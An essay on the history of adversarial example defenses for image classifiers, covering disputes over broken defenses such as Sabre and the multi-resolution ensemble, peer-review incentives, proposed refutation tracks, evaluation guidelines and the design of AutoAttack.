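Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no authors tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, that a third did in 2018, and that nearly all did by 2020. The study is discouraging because the defenses still failed about as often as before. The 2020 estimate may be too high, though, because by the attackers' own descriptions three of the thirteen papers contained no analysis of adaptive attacks.

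Croce and others (2022) examined another nine defenses, all of which work at test time by adjusting the model or the image as each input arrives. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists that study among the papers that broke many defenses at once. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles built from image transformations were also less robust to adaptive attack than expected.

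### Sabre

Disputes over single defenses have sometimes been harder to settle. In 2023, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called AI-Guardian. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found it no more robust than an undefended model. The language model GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code under his direction. The next year the conference accepted Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, which filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it.

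Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on Sabre succeeded only 11% of the time on CIFAR-10. They also reported that a speech classifier was right 83.57% of the time on ordinary recordings and 95.68% of the time under attack. They attributed this to Sabre removing noise from all inputs and filtering more strongly when there is more of it. Carlini thought the higher accuracy under attack showed that the attack was broken, and found the one-line bug already described. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how Diallo and Patras then released new versions of the code, each of which Carlini broke.

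| Release | What had changed | Carlini's edit to the code | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | | Removed a function call | 0% |
| Second | Inputs now rounded | Added a function call | 0% |
| Third, late May 2024 | A different rounding step | Switched off one line during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | No rounding | Added a minus sign | 4% |

Diallo and Patras accepted the first break, then said that the rounding had always been part of Sabre and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. They did not supply a model with the second release, so Carlini trained one himself and broke the defense on it. They replied that the code was incomplete for CIFAR-10. When they removed the rounding in June, they said that this version matched the original experiments. Carlini points out that the experiments can't have both included and omitted the rounding.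 He also doubts that the fourth release is the original code, because running their own attack on it raises accuracy to 100%, while the paper reports 93%. He sent them a list of adversarial examples to check against this release, but they did not confirm whether the examples worked, despite several requests.

This is Carlini's account, but he prints Diallo and Patras's reply to his main criticisms in full, and it shows that the two sides disagreed about what the paper had claimed. Diallo and Patras took "adaptive attack" to mean picking the most effective of several standard attacks for each picture, and they considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the paper's scope. They also excluded attacks that don't use gradients, arguing that their threat model covered only gradient-based ones. Carlini answers that an attacker who can compute a gradient can always ignore it, and that hundreds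 of papers already offer robustness to a fixed list of attacks. He has the stronger argument on both points, because a defender who uses a threat model to rule out particular search methods is only describing the tests that the defense happened to pass.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini breaks an unnamed defense from the same conference by changing one character, which takes accuracy from 92% without an attack to 5% under attack. The defense is almost certainly Sabre, because in both the talk and the paper the authors' own attack raises accuracy to 100% and reversing the attack's direction breaks the model. Accuracy under attack is 5% in the talk and 4% in the paper, a difference that may arise because the talk used only some of the test pictures. The demonstration is slightly unfair, because Carlini presents it as a published paper that one character can break,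 but the added minus sign broke the fourth release of the code, which he himself argues was not used for the paper's experiments. Breaking the code first published with the paper took a change to one line.

### A break that was itself wrong

The attackers made the error in the case of *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Their defense shows a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. They claimed that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Attacks on the network also tended to change pictures in ways a person could interpret, such as adding features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a side effect of robustness.

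Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published a break of the multi-resolution self-ensemble defense late in 2024. Their attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture. A red value of 120 could therefore reach 128 after one stage, 136 after two and 144 after three. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the limit. The attackers had evidently not subtracted the original pictures from the altered ones, which would have exposed the mistake.

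Zhang and colleagues corrected the report and merged it with a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), opens with a notice about the error and thanks Fort for finding it. The corrected attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a second program that shares no code with the attack.

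The claim of high robustness therefore failed, although the new figures are limited. They come from 100 test images per dataset and apply only to the model that the public code produces, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger models behind their highest scores. Some of those models also used adversarial training.

Fort maintains that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attackers respect the budget. This is compatible with the corrected results, since an ordinary undefended network would have none. The two sides still disagree about how to interpret the altered pictures. Fort observes that attacks within the budget often change a picture in ways that a person would also see as moving it toward the wrong class, and suggests that researchers reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is true of some changes but not others.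 They point to ME-Net as an earlier defense that was easy to interpret and only slightly robust.

Fort found the bug within about two months, and the two sides then agreed on nearly all the facts. The Sabre dispute lasted about as long but ended without agreement, even though the evidence was simpler. The main difference seems to be that both sides in the first dispute accepted the same threat model and were willing to look at each other's images.

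### What happened to broken defenses afterwards

A published defense stays in the literature after it is broken. Two years after defensive distillation was broken, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) described the method and the evidence in its favor, then reported the break only as a claim, writing that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it. Anyone could have checked that claim by running the attack. The survey gave distillation its own entry, instead of listing it under gradient masking, because the method was popular.

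Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), stated that distillation does not significantly improve robustness, but still recommended three lines of further research on the method, including tests with other networks and other distance measures. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports the original defense, the attack on it, gradient masking as the explanation, and the revised version by some of the same authors.

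Tramèr and colleagues broke ME-Net two months after its publication in December 2019. More than four years later, Diallo and Patras used it as a baseline for Sabre without mentioning the break, which Carlini says they knew about. In their reply, they defend the choice on the grounds that ME-Net resembles Sabre and "provides high levels of robustness when evaluated as proposed in the original paper". But a defense looks robust under its original test whenever that test was too weak, so readers could learn very little from the comparison. Diallo and Patras also missed a useful warning, since Carlini found that Sabre obfuscated gradients in much the same way as ME-Net.

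Researchers sometimes cite a defense they know has been broken, so a citation count alone can't show how many of them missed the break. Carlini helped break defensive distillation, and *AutoAdvExBench*, which he co-wrote, cites it alongside adversarial training as an example of a defense that changes how a model learns.

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) tries to repair the kind of ensemble that Verma and Swami proposed and Tramèr and colleagues broke. It tests new designs against adaptive attacks from the start, examines why earlier versions had so little robustness, and reports that these ensembles do better than ordinary ones. It also adds a form of adversarial training to improve the results. This is probably the most constructive response to a break in the record, and it came from researchers other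 than Verma and Swami.

### How representative the record is

Researchers have tested too few defenses to establish that most fail, let alone the stronger claim by Zhang and colleagues that defenses without proofs, other than those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception".

*AutoAdvExBench* gives a rough idea of the total number of defenses. To build a collection of defenses for testing AI systems, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from ten years of online preprints. A simple classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o narrowed those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then selected by hand 211 papers that definitely proposed one, had public code and differed meaningfully from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46.

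Carlini and colleagues count "over thirty" peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. The studies they cite for that figure do not include the ICLR 2018 re-evaluation or the work on distillation and Sabre. Adding those brings the total to a little over forty, assuming that no defense appears twice, which is less than 3% of the 1,652 candidates. The share of real defenses is certainly higher, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately let many irrelevant papers into the candidate pool. Dividing by 211 would also be wrong, because some of the broken defenses had no public code and would not be in that group.

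The untested majority of defenses might be better or worse than the tested few, because attackers don't choose targets at random. Some targets looked weak from the start. Sabre's reported results were impossible, and Tramèr and colleagues initially thought ME-Net was too similar to methods that others had already broken. But they also looked for strong targets. They picked ensembles that appeared to be the best of their kind, and they initially expected Yin and colleagues' defense to withstand their attacks. Considering only defenses accepted at a leading conference should, if anything, have screened out the poorest work.

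Unpublished failed attacks are a more serious problem. If an attacker tries to break twenty defenses, succeeds with ten and writes a paper about only those ten, readers see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 50%. Carlini and colleagues say that the research community doesn't usually treat breaking a single defense as a contribution, so a failed attempt on one is even less likely to be published. Papers that break a single defense therefore provide almost no evidence of how often defenses fail.

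The ICLR 2018 and 2020 studies largely avoid this problem, because the attackers chose which defenses to test by a stated rule and reported every result. Together they broke 20 of 22 defenses, at least in part. If one in five defenses like those in the 2020 study were robust, the chance that all thirteen in a random sample would fail is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%. The attackers did not sample at random, so this figure is only a guide, but it suggests that robust defenses of this kind were rare.

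Both studies leave out large parts of the field. Athalye and colleagues excluded defenses with proofs, and Tramèr and colleagues passed over near-duplicates because they wanted thirteen distinct ideas. According to Carlini and colleagues, the literature contains dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ in how the model learns but look the same to an attacker. Counting each variant separately, rather than counting distinct ideas, would lower the failure rate considerably. The record supports a narrower statement than Zhang and colleagues make: between 2018 and 2020, a new defense at a leading machine learning conference that relied on neither adversarial training nor a proof was very likely to be much weaker than its authors said.

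Nobody knows whether most other published defenses work. Carlini and colleagues could not run the code for 165 papers, but they note that these papers may still be correct, since the usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. An outsider who wanted to test one of those defenses today would first have to rebuild it.

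## Why researchers broke each other's defenses

Breaking a colleague's defense takes time, can start a quarrel, and often yields no new method. In *Why I attack* (2024), a reply to a professor who had criticized him on a public chat server, Carlini admits that he attacks systems because he enjoys solving puzzles, not out of a desire to do good. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), an essay accompanying a study of thirteen defenses, he says that "someone was wrong on the internet" was a pretty big part of why he and his co-authors wrote the study.

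Enjoyment may explain why one person chose to attack defenses. But other researchers would not have cited the results and given them awards unless they regarded attacks on published work as legitimate research, as people in computer security already did.

### Habits from cryptography

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, is an ordinary part of cryptography. Designers publish a cipher so that others can attack it, and people trust it only after many capable attackers have failed. Kerckhoffs' principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when everyone knows the method, supports this practice because publishing such a cipher doesn't make it less secure.

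Cryptanalysts learn by breaking things. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Bruce Schneier (1999) explained that no book taught the skill and that the field moved too fast for one to stay current. A student "simply has to break algorithm after algorithm", inventing new techniques and modifying old ones. Carlini learned in much the same way. David Wagner, his co-author on the early breaks, also chaired the committee for his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018). In the podcast interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini describes going through a long list of things he has broken and looking for the pattern that a new defense fits. He and Kurakin have since written a self-study course on evaluating adversarial robustness. Carlini and colleagues describe its exercises in *AutoAdvExBench* as defenses from the literature, rewritten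 to be as easy to analyze as possible.

Most people who proposed defenses had no such training. Carlini wrote in 2020 that the security mindset does not come easily, especially to people from machine learning. Cryptographers expect an attacker to study a design and look for its weakest part, whereas machine learning researchers usually test a model on fixed data that nobody chose to defeat it.

Security researchers also expect a claim to be specific enough to refute. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, quotes Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. He objected that its designers called it private without saying what that meant, so nobody could ever write a paper claiming to break it. InstaHide still took second place in a research prize. A vague claim is safer for its author than a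 precise one, and the agreed perturbation budgets for adversarial examples made it harder to be vague.

### Credit for attacks

Machine learning conferences sometimes rewarded attackers. In 2018, ICML gave one of its two best paper awards to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for their study of obfuscated gradients. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the study third among all papers from that conference, based on citations in research papers and patents. A commercial ranking is weak evidence of quality, but it shows that a paper about other people's failures could attract as much attention as nearly any new method.

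Another attack paper won ICML's Test of Time award, which honors work from ten years earlier. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the award went to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for a paper on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The committee praised it as one of the earliest and most influential papers on a now widely studied subject.

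Biggio, Nelson and Laskov helped open a new line of attack. Athalye and colleagues gave a common explanation for the failure of seven defenses and introduced general methods for getting past them. Because both papers were novel, their awards don't show that the field would have valued a competent attack that used a familiar technique against one defense.

Carlini and colleagues write that a single break seldom counts as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to identify a new failure mode and break around ten defenses at once. An outsider who breaks a defense a few months after its publication may not have enough for a paper unless the flaw is new or the outsider can find several more defenses that share it.

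Criticism of other kinds of work on adversarial examples could also go largely unnoticed. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are "features", real patterns in the data that models learn to use, rather than "bugs". Nakkiran replied with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* in the online journal Distill. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the reply has 2% as many citations as the original. Short replies to influential papers probably get fewer citations in any field, so this comparison does not by itself show a bias against criticism. It does suggest that the reception of the obfuscated gradients paper was exceptional.

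If a refutation must be novel, it becomes less valuable as the mistake it exposes becomes more common. Researchers learn something from the first paper to show that a defense merely hides its gradients, but from the twentieth they learn only that another defense does not work. Carlini writes of the 2020 study that its thirteen defenses failed in basically the same way as earlier ones and that breaking them produced no deep new lesson. The new finding was that two years of warnings had made so little difference, which no single break could have shown.

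Because attackers need to collect several breaks, one who finds a flaw in a single defense has a reason to wait before publishing, and other researchers may build on that defense in the meantime. No source shows how often attackers waited, but the large studies were spread out, appearing in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022.

An attacker still has work to do after breaking a defense. Carlini says in the *Adversarial Mind* interview that a defense from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, almost certainly Sabre, took him an hour or two to break, and that he was "not developing new science". He then argued with its authors for about two months. A researcher who needed publications would have had little reason to take this on.

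### A handful of attackers

The author lists of the studies that tested many defenses at once show how few people did this work.

| Study | Defenses examined | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors, 2017 | 10 | Carlini, Wagner |
| ICLR 2018 defenses | 9 | Athalye, Carlini, Wagner |
| Conference defenses, 2020 | 13 | Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel, Mądry |
| Test-time defenses, 2022 | 9 | Croce and others, without Carlini |

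Six people wrote the first three studies, which together examined 32 defenses, and Carlini worked on all three. He also broke defensive distillation with Wagner and attacked the multi-resolution ensemble with Zhang, Nikolić and Tramèr. He broke the honeypot defense, AI-Guardian and Sabre on his own.

In the *Adversarial Mind* interview, the host asks Carlini whether he has published more attacks than the rest of the field combined. Carlini limits the claim to defenses of image classifiers against adversarial examples. He thinks the papers he co-wrote had probably broken more of these than everyone else's combined, at least as of the previous year. He attributes this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to defenses before other people, so that others do less of it.

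Other explanations are possible. Carlini had skills that few others had, and an established researcher can more safely spend time on results that count for little. A doctoral student would have taken a bigger risk, because single breaks rarely counted as contributions and the researchers whose defense was broken might later review the student's papers. Still, the concentration is hard to reconcile with a strong general incentive. If breaking defenses had been a reliable way to build a career, many more people would have done it, given how little effort the attacks took.

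How many defenses were attacked also depended on what a few people wanted to work on. Carlini co-wrote about twenty papers in 2024 but recalls that perhaps two of them were mainly about breaking particular defenses. For one of those two, on language models, students did the technical work and he advised. Most of his other work that year was on broader questions, such as how vulnerable real systems are and what can be said about the privacy of neural networks in general.

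The same group of researchers also writes much of the commentary on the field. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. This overlap gives little reason to doubt the breaks themselves, since anyone can check an adversarial example. The group's explanations of why defenses keep failing are harder to check, and the researchers whose defenses were broken have published much less on the question.

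### What authors and reviewers stood to gain

In his 2020 essay, Carlini gives three reasons why conferences kept accepting defenses that did not work.

Carlini begins with the difficulty of the test. He considers it a big improvement that most of the thirteen teams tried to break their own defense, but none of them found a strong attack. Many also argued at length that their results did not come from gradients that merely hindered the attacker's search. Carlini says they were wrong in every case, which goes a little too far, since the study traced some failures to a badly chosen loss. Still, these teams seem to have learned to expect this objection from reviewers without learning how to tell whether it applied.

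Conferences also had too few reviewers who could judge how a defense had been evaluated. Carlini writes that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between fifty and a hundred papers proposing defenses. Even if nine in ten of these had gone to someone with the right experience, five to ten papers at each conference would have had no reviewer able to spot a weak attack. Carlini says some of them would get in "by pure luck".

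Finally, authors had little reason to look hard for attacks on their own defenses because, he says, conferences do not accept negative results. He doesn't accuse anyone of doing a poor evaluation on purpose. Strong attacks take time to develop, and nobody required them.

These pressures can favor weak evaluations even when everyone is honest. Suppose two teams invent the same defense, and its true robust accuracy is 45%, about what ordinary adversarial training achieves. One team attacks it skillfully and reports 46%. The other uses a weaker attack and reports 65%. Reviewers accept the second paper because it appears to improve on adversarial training by about 20 points, while the first appears to offer no improvement. A conference that selects papers for high scores therefore also selects for weak attacks.

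Carlini's largest concern was that reviewers also preferred sweeping claims. As far as he could tell, authors could get a defense accepted only by claiming it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He says he knew of good papers that defended against a more restricted attacker and never got into a conference. Yet he thought basically any paper claiming strong results under all threat models was wrong. He would have preferred small advances that held up.

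A restricted threat model, as Carlini uses the term, limits what an attacker can access or change. For example, a defender might reasonably assume that an attacker can query a model but cannot see its weights, or can change only part of an image. The term does not cover a limit on the attacker's search method, like the one Diallo and Patras claimed for Sabre.

His account of what reviewers wanted is an impression, as he gives no rejection figures and names none of the modest papers. It also seems exaggerated, because many of the broken defenses were claimed to be robust only to small changes under one measure of distance. Cascade adversarial training is a counterexample on accuracy, since ICLR accepted it in 2018 with a claimed 16% on CIFAR-10. A weaker version of his complaint is more plausible, namely that claiming a large gain improved a paper's chances and that reviewers gave authors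 little credit for stating limits.

The history of broken defenses may have made this worse. Reviewers who have seen dozens of defenses fail have good reason to ask whether a new one would stop a stronger attacker. But if they treat every limit in the threat model as an admission of weakness, they push authors toward claims that are too broad to be true.

### Novelty bias in the rest of machine learning

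Similar complaints came from other parts of machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) says that peer review "places a premium on technical novelty" and suggests that authors respond by emphasizing complicated models and unnecessary mathematics. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take equations as a sign of technical depth.

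Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements in language modeling that had been credited to new network designs. They found that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Like a broken defense, each new design had looked good because of how it was tested. But unlike a tuned older model, which still performs its task, a broken defense may provide no protection at all.

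Lipton and Steinhardt describe reviewers much as Carlini does. Rapid growth had left fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and they suspect that inexperienced ones are more likely to demand a novel design. They add that even a reviewer who notices a flaw might accept the paper, because researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere without fixing the flaw, and the next reviewers may miss it. They call these causes speculation.

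They suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" A paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results should be rated above a paper that combines three ideas and reports the same gain without testing them separately. Asking this question about defenses would protect authors who attack their own work thoroughly and report a lower score as a result.

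Lipton and Steinhardt also consider the objection that faster, less careful publication may produce more progress overall. A breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but those tests might not have been worth the delay. This argument is weaker for defenses. Anyone could confirm the image classifier's accuracy on the test data without knowing which techniques mattered, but a defense's score means little until someone has tried hard to lower it.

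Lipton and Steinhardt wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" for a 2018 debates workshop at ICML, and asked machine learning conferences to make room for critical writing. They took most of their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, because they did not want to single out junior people who could not reply on equal terms. That same year, ICML's main conference gave a best paper award to Athalye and colleagues, who had named every team whose defense they broke. At least a few adversarial example researchers had made direct criticism of named papers more acceptable in their field than it was elsewhere.

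Seven years later, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that critics still had trouble getting attention for their work. One researcher discovered that a new training algorithm looked better than the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the research community would not value one. Another submitted a critical study to the journal TMLR, which explicitly invites reproducibility work, and still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience, and that most of the stories probably have another side.

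They also mention an award-winning critique by Agarwal and colleagues. It re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. The successful critique again covered many papers at once. This suggests that adversarial example research rewarded such studies by much the same standard as other fields, but was unusual in how often someone carried one out.

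### Whether attacks changed what conferences accepted

If the breaking norm had fully offset novelty bias, conferences should have become less likely to accept defenses that did not work. There is little evidence that they did. Leading machine learning conferences had accepted all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, most after the 2018 award. The criticism had led reviewers to expect an adaptive attack in each paper, but a weak one was enough to satisfy them.

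Security conferences, where Kerckhoffs' principle is familiar, had the same problem with the honeypot defense, AI-Guardian and Sabre, so a shortage of people with a security background at machine learning conferences can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers need practice in evaluating this kind of defense as well as a general commitment to adversarial thinking.

The threat of a later attack was also too weak to deter authors. Carlini's figures imply 150 to 300 submissions a year across the three machine learning conferences, although some were probably resubmissions of rejected papers. If the conferences had accepted only one in ten, they would have added 15 to 30 defenses a year. Attackers refuted a little over forty in about eight years, so an author could reasonably expect that nobody would publish an attack on their defense.

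Authors faced no formal penalty when their defenses were broken. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction. Nobody can make authors withdraw a paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. A broken defense therefore still counts as a publication at a leading conference.

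In adversarial example research, a refutation could overcome the bias toward novelty only if it was new or large enough to count as a discovery. Such refutations were influential, and they were rare in other parts of machine learning. But reviewers still had to choose among new methods they had little ability to test, and people who could test a method had little to gain from doing so.

### A proposed track for refutations

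Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to reward ordinary refutations as well. In a paper in the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track, they proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. Conferences would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, and the original authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer this to reforming ordinary peer review because reviewers have only a few weeks for each batch of papers, and deep flaws take longer to find.

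Reviewers for the track would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. Significance would depend on how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding. Because the criticized work's influence would count, a routine attack on a well-known defense could qualify without a new technique, although a similar attack on an obscure one probably could not.

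The idea has a precedent in the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021 because its main track gave researchers too little incentive to do that work. Skeptics could reply that main tracks already accept important critiques, such as the one by Athalye and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques fare worse in review because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to its authors.

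They take two other objections more seriously. A dedicated track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can themselves be wrong. As an example of the second, they cite the faulty attack on the multi-resolution ensemble and say that the attackers discovered the error themselves. In fact, Fort, one of the defense's authors, found it. This supports their proposal better than their own version does, because it shows why the original authors should take part in the review.

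NeurIPS had not created the track by its 2026 conference, but it made two related changes. It now asks authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026). Its two examples of negative results, neither of which refutes a specific published method, are a proof that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once and a study showing that the usual theories did not explain why neural networks work on new data.

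Few breaks would probably qualify as negative results, because the NeurIPS guidelines require such results to be surprising and "run counter to a popularly held understanding". By 2026, most people who know the record of published defenses would not be surprised that a new one had failed. The rule therefore excludes routine refutations most strictly in the fields where published claims fail most often. Authors could instead submit a break under the general type, where reviewers may treat new insights from evaluating existing methods as equal to a new method, but they would still need an insight beyond the failure itself. The position paper track has a similar requirement, since NeurIPS judges those papers on novelty too.

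The second change is more promising. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting people to repeat published experiments, has become an official track. *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, and says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. The organizers want studies that test the limits of specific claims, and an adaptive attack on a defense seems to qualify.

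NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Authors must first get their study accepted by TMLR, which will publish it in its own proceedings instead of those of NeurIPS. They will then present it at the NeurIPS conference in Sydney in December 2026. The call covers claims from papers published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. An attack on Sabre, AI-Guardian or the honeypot defense would not qualify, because all three were published before 2025 and at security conferences.

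## Guidelines, standard attacks and leaderboards

A handful of attackers could not test every new defense, so they tried to teach authors and reviewers how to do it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got a second talk at ICML 2018 because they won the best paper award, and Carlini devoted it to advice on testing defenses.

In the written version, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) uses a toy cipher to explain why a defense must be tested against an attack designed for it. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the obvious attack shifts every letter back by 13. Switching to 14 places stops this attack but makes the cipher no safer. Carlini adds that well over half of the 200 or so defense papers then online already stopped existing attacks, so another defense that did only this was no advance.

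### The 2019 guidelines

On his page, Carlini now tells readers to instead use *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide he wrote with eight others. One of them was Nicolas Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini and Wagner had broken three years earlier. The guide includes a checklist of common flaws. Carlini and colleagues say they added each item because they knew of several broken evaluations where checking it would have revealed the problem.

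The most serious items are those that attackers had stressed from the start: stating a threat model, attacking the whole defense with an attack adapted to it, checking for signs of a faulty search, and releasing the code and trained model. Many of the others are small experiments that authors can run on their own attack.

| What the guide asks for | Why |
|---|---|
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs | If attacks are rare, a defense that causes many ordinary errors may do more harm than good. |
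| Plot accuracy against the size of the budget | Accuracy should eventually fall to zero. If it levels off higher up, the attack is faulty. |
| Double the number of attack steps | If this finds more adversarial examples, the first search stopped too early. |
| Use attacks that differ in kind | Near-identical attacks tend to fail for the same reason. |
| Include attacks not used in training | The model may have learned to defeat only the attack it trained on. |
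| Fix a random defense's choices at one value | If the attack still fails, it probably has some other fault. |
| Remove the protective parts and attack the rest | If the rest still looks robust, something else is blocking the attack. |
| Try any new attack on a model known to be weak | An attack that never works proves nothing when it fails. |
| Compare with corrected scores for older defenses | If a later attack cut a claimed 99% to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%. |

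The advice on attack steps shows why the guide recommends experiments over fixed numbers. In 2018, Carlini recommended 1,000 steps as a safe starting point. The guide says this is usually enough for CIFAR-10 but mentions an attack that needed a million. In both cases, doubling the steps checks whether the attack has used enough.

Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to combine their attacks picture by picture. Suppose that, out of ten pictures, one attack fools the model on pictures 1 to 6 and another on pictures 5 to 9. Tested separately, they leave the model with 40% and 50% accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given picture, so the robust accuracy is at most 10%.

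The checklist begins with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues also expected authors to make different mistakes in future, and thought outsiders should keep re-testing defenses even if every author followed the guide. At the time, they counted one paper that re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

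### Following a rule without testing much

Adaptive attacks were almost unknown in defense papers in 2017 but standard by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the code for every defense in their 2020 sample was public or available on request. They credit community efforts and guidelines with a noticeable effect on authors' behavior, although the awards and the earlier breaks probably contributed too. Yet all thirteen defenses in the sample failed, including five published in 2020, the year after the guide.

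One reason is that authors often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how the new defense differed. For example, an author who adds a preprocessing step might run BPDA because it defeated a similar step in 2018. An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense, so BPDA may be as static against the new defense as any standard attack. But a reviewer looking for an adaptive attack will still see BPDA in the paper.

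Authors can also run a sanity check without testing their defense properly. Xiao and colleagues compared black-box and white-box attacks on k-WTA, as the guide recommends, but their black-box attacks were too weak to reveal the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, which usually presented the successful attack without explaining how the attackers had found it or what else they had tried. Authors could copy the attack but not the reasoning behind it. The 2020 study therefore describes each break from the first reading of the defense paper onward, including the attackers' initial guesses. Readers can pause after the description of each defense and think about how they would attack it.

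Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a different remedy in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had also noticed that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defenses poorly. They attributed this to the lack of a reliable test that didn't need tuning for each defense, and built one called AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack

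AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. It counts a picture as broken if any of the four finds an adversarial example within the budget.

The first is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. The ordinary version uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. The new version begins with steps twice as large as the budget, so that it can explore the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, its first steps are 16/255 and its first check comes after 22 of them. If fewer than three-quarters of those steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. It also halves the step size if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the previous check.

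The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to each class. If the model is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defense can cause this by multiplying all its class scores by a large number, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein's "difference of logits ratio" cancels the effect:

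$$
\text{loss} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}
$$

Here *c* is the model's score for the correct class, *w* is its highest score for any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the model gives a picture of a cat 5 points for cat, 3 for truck and 1 for ship, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5 but would make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

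The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and no gradients. It makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, querying the model up to 5,000 times per picture.

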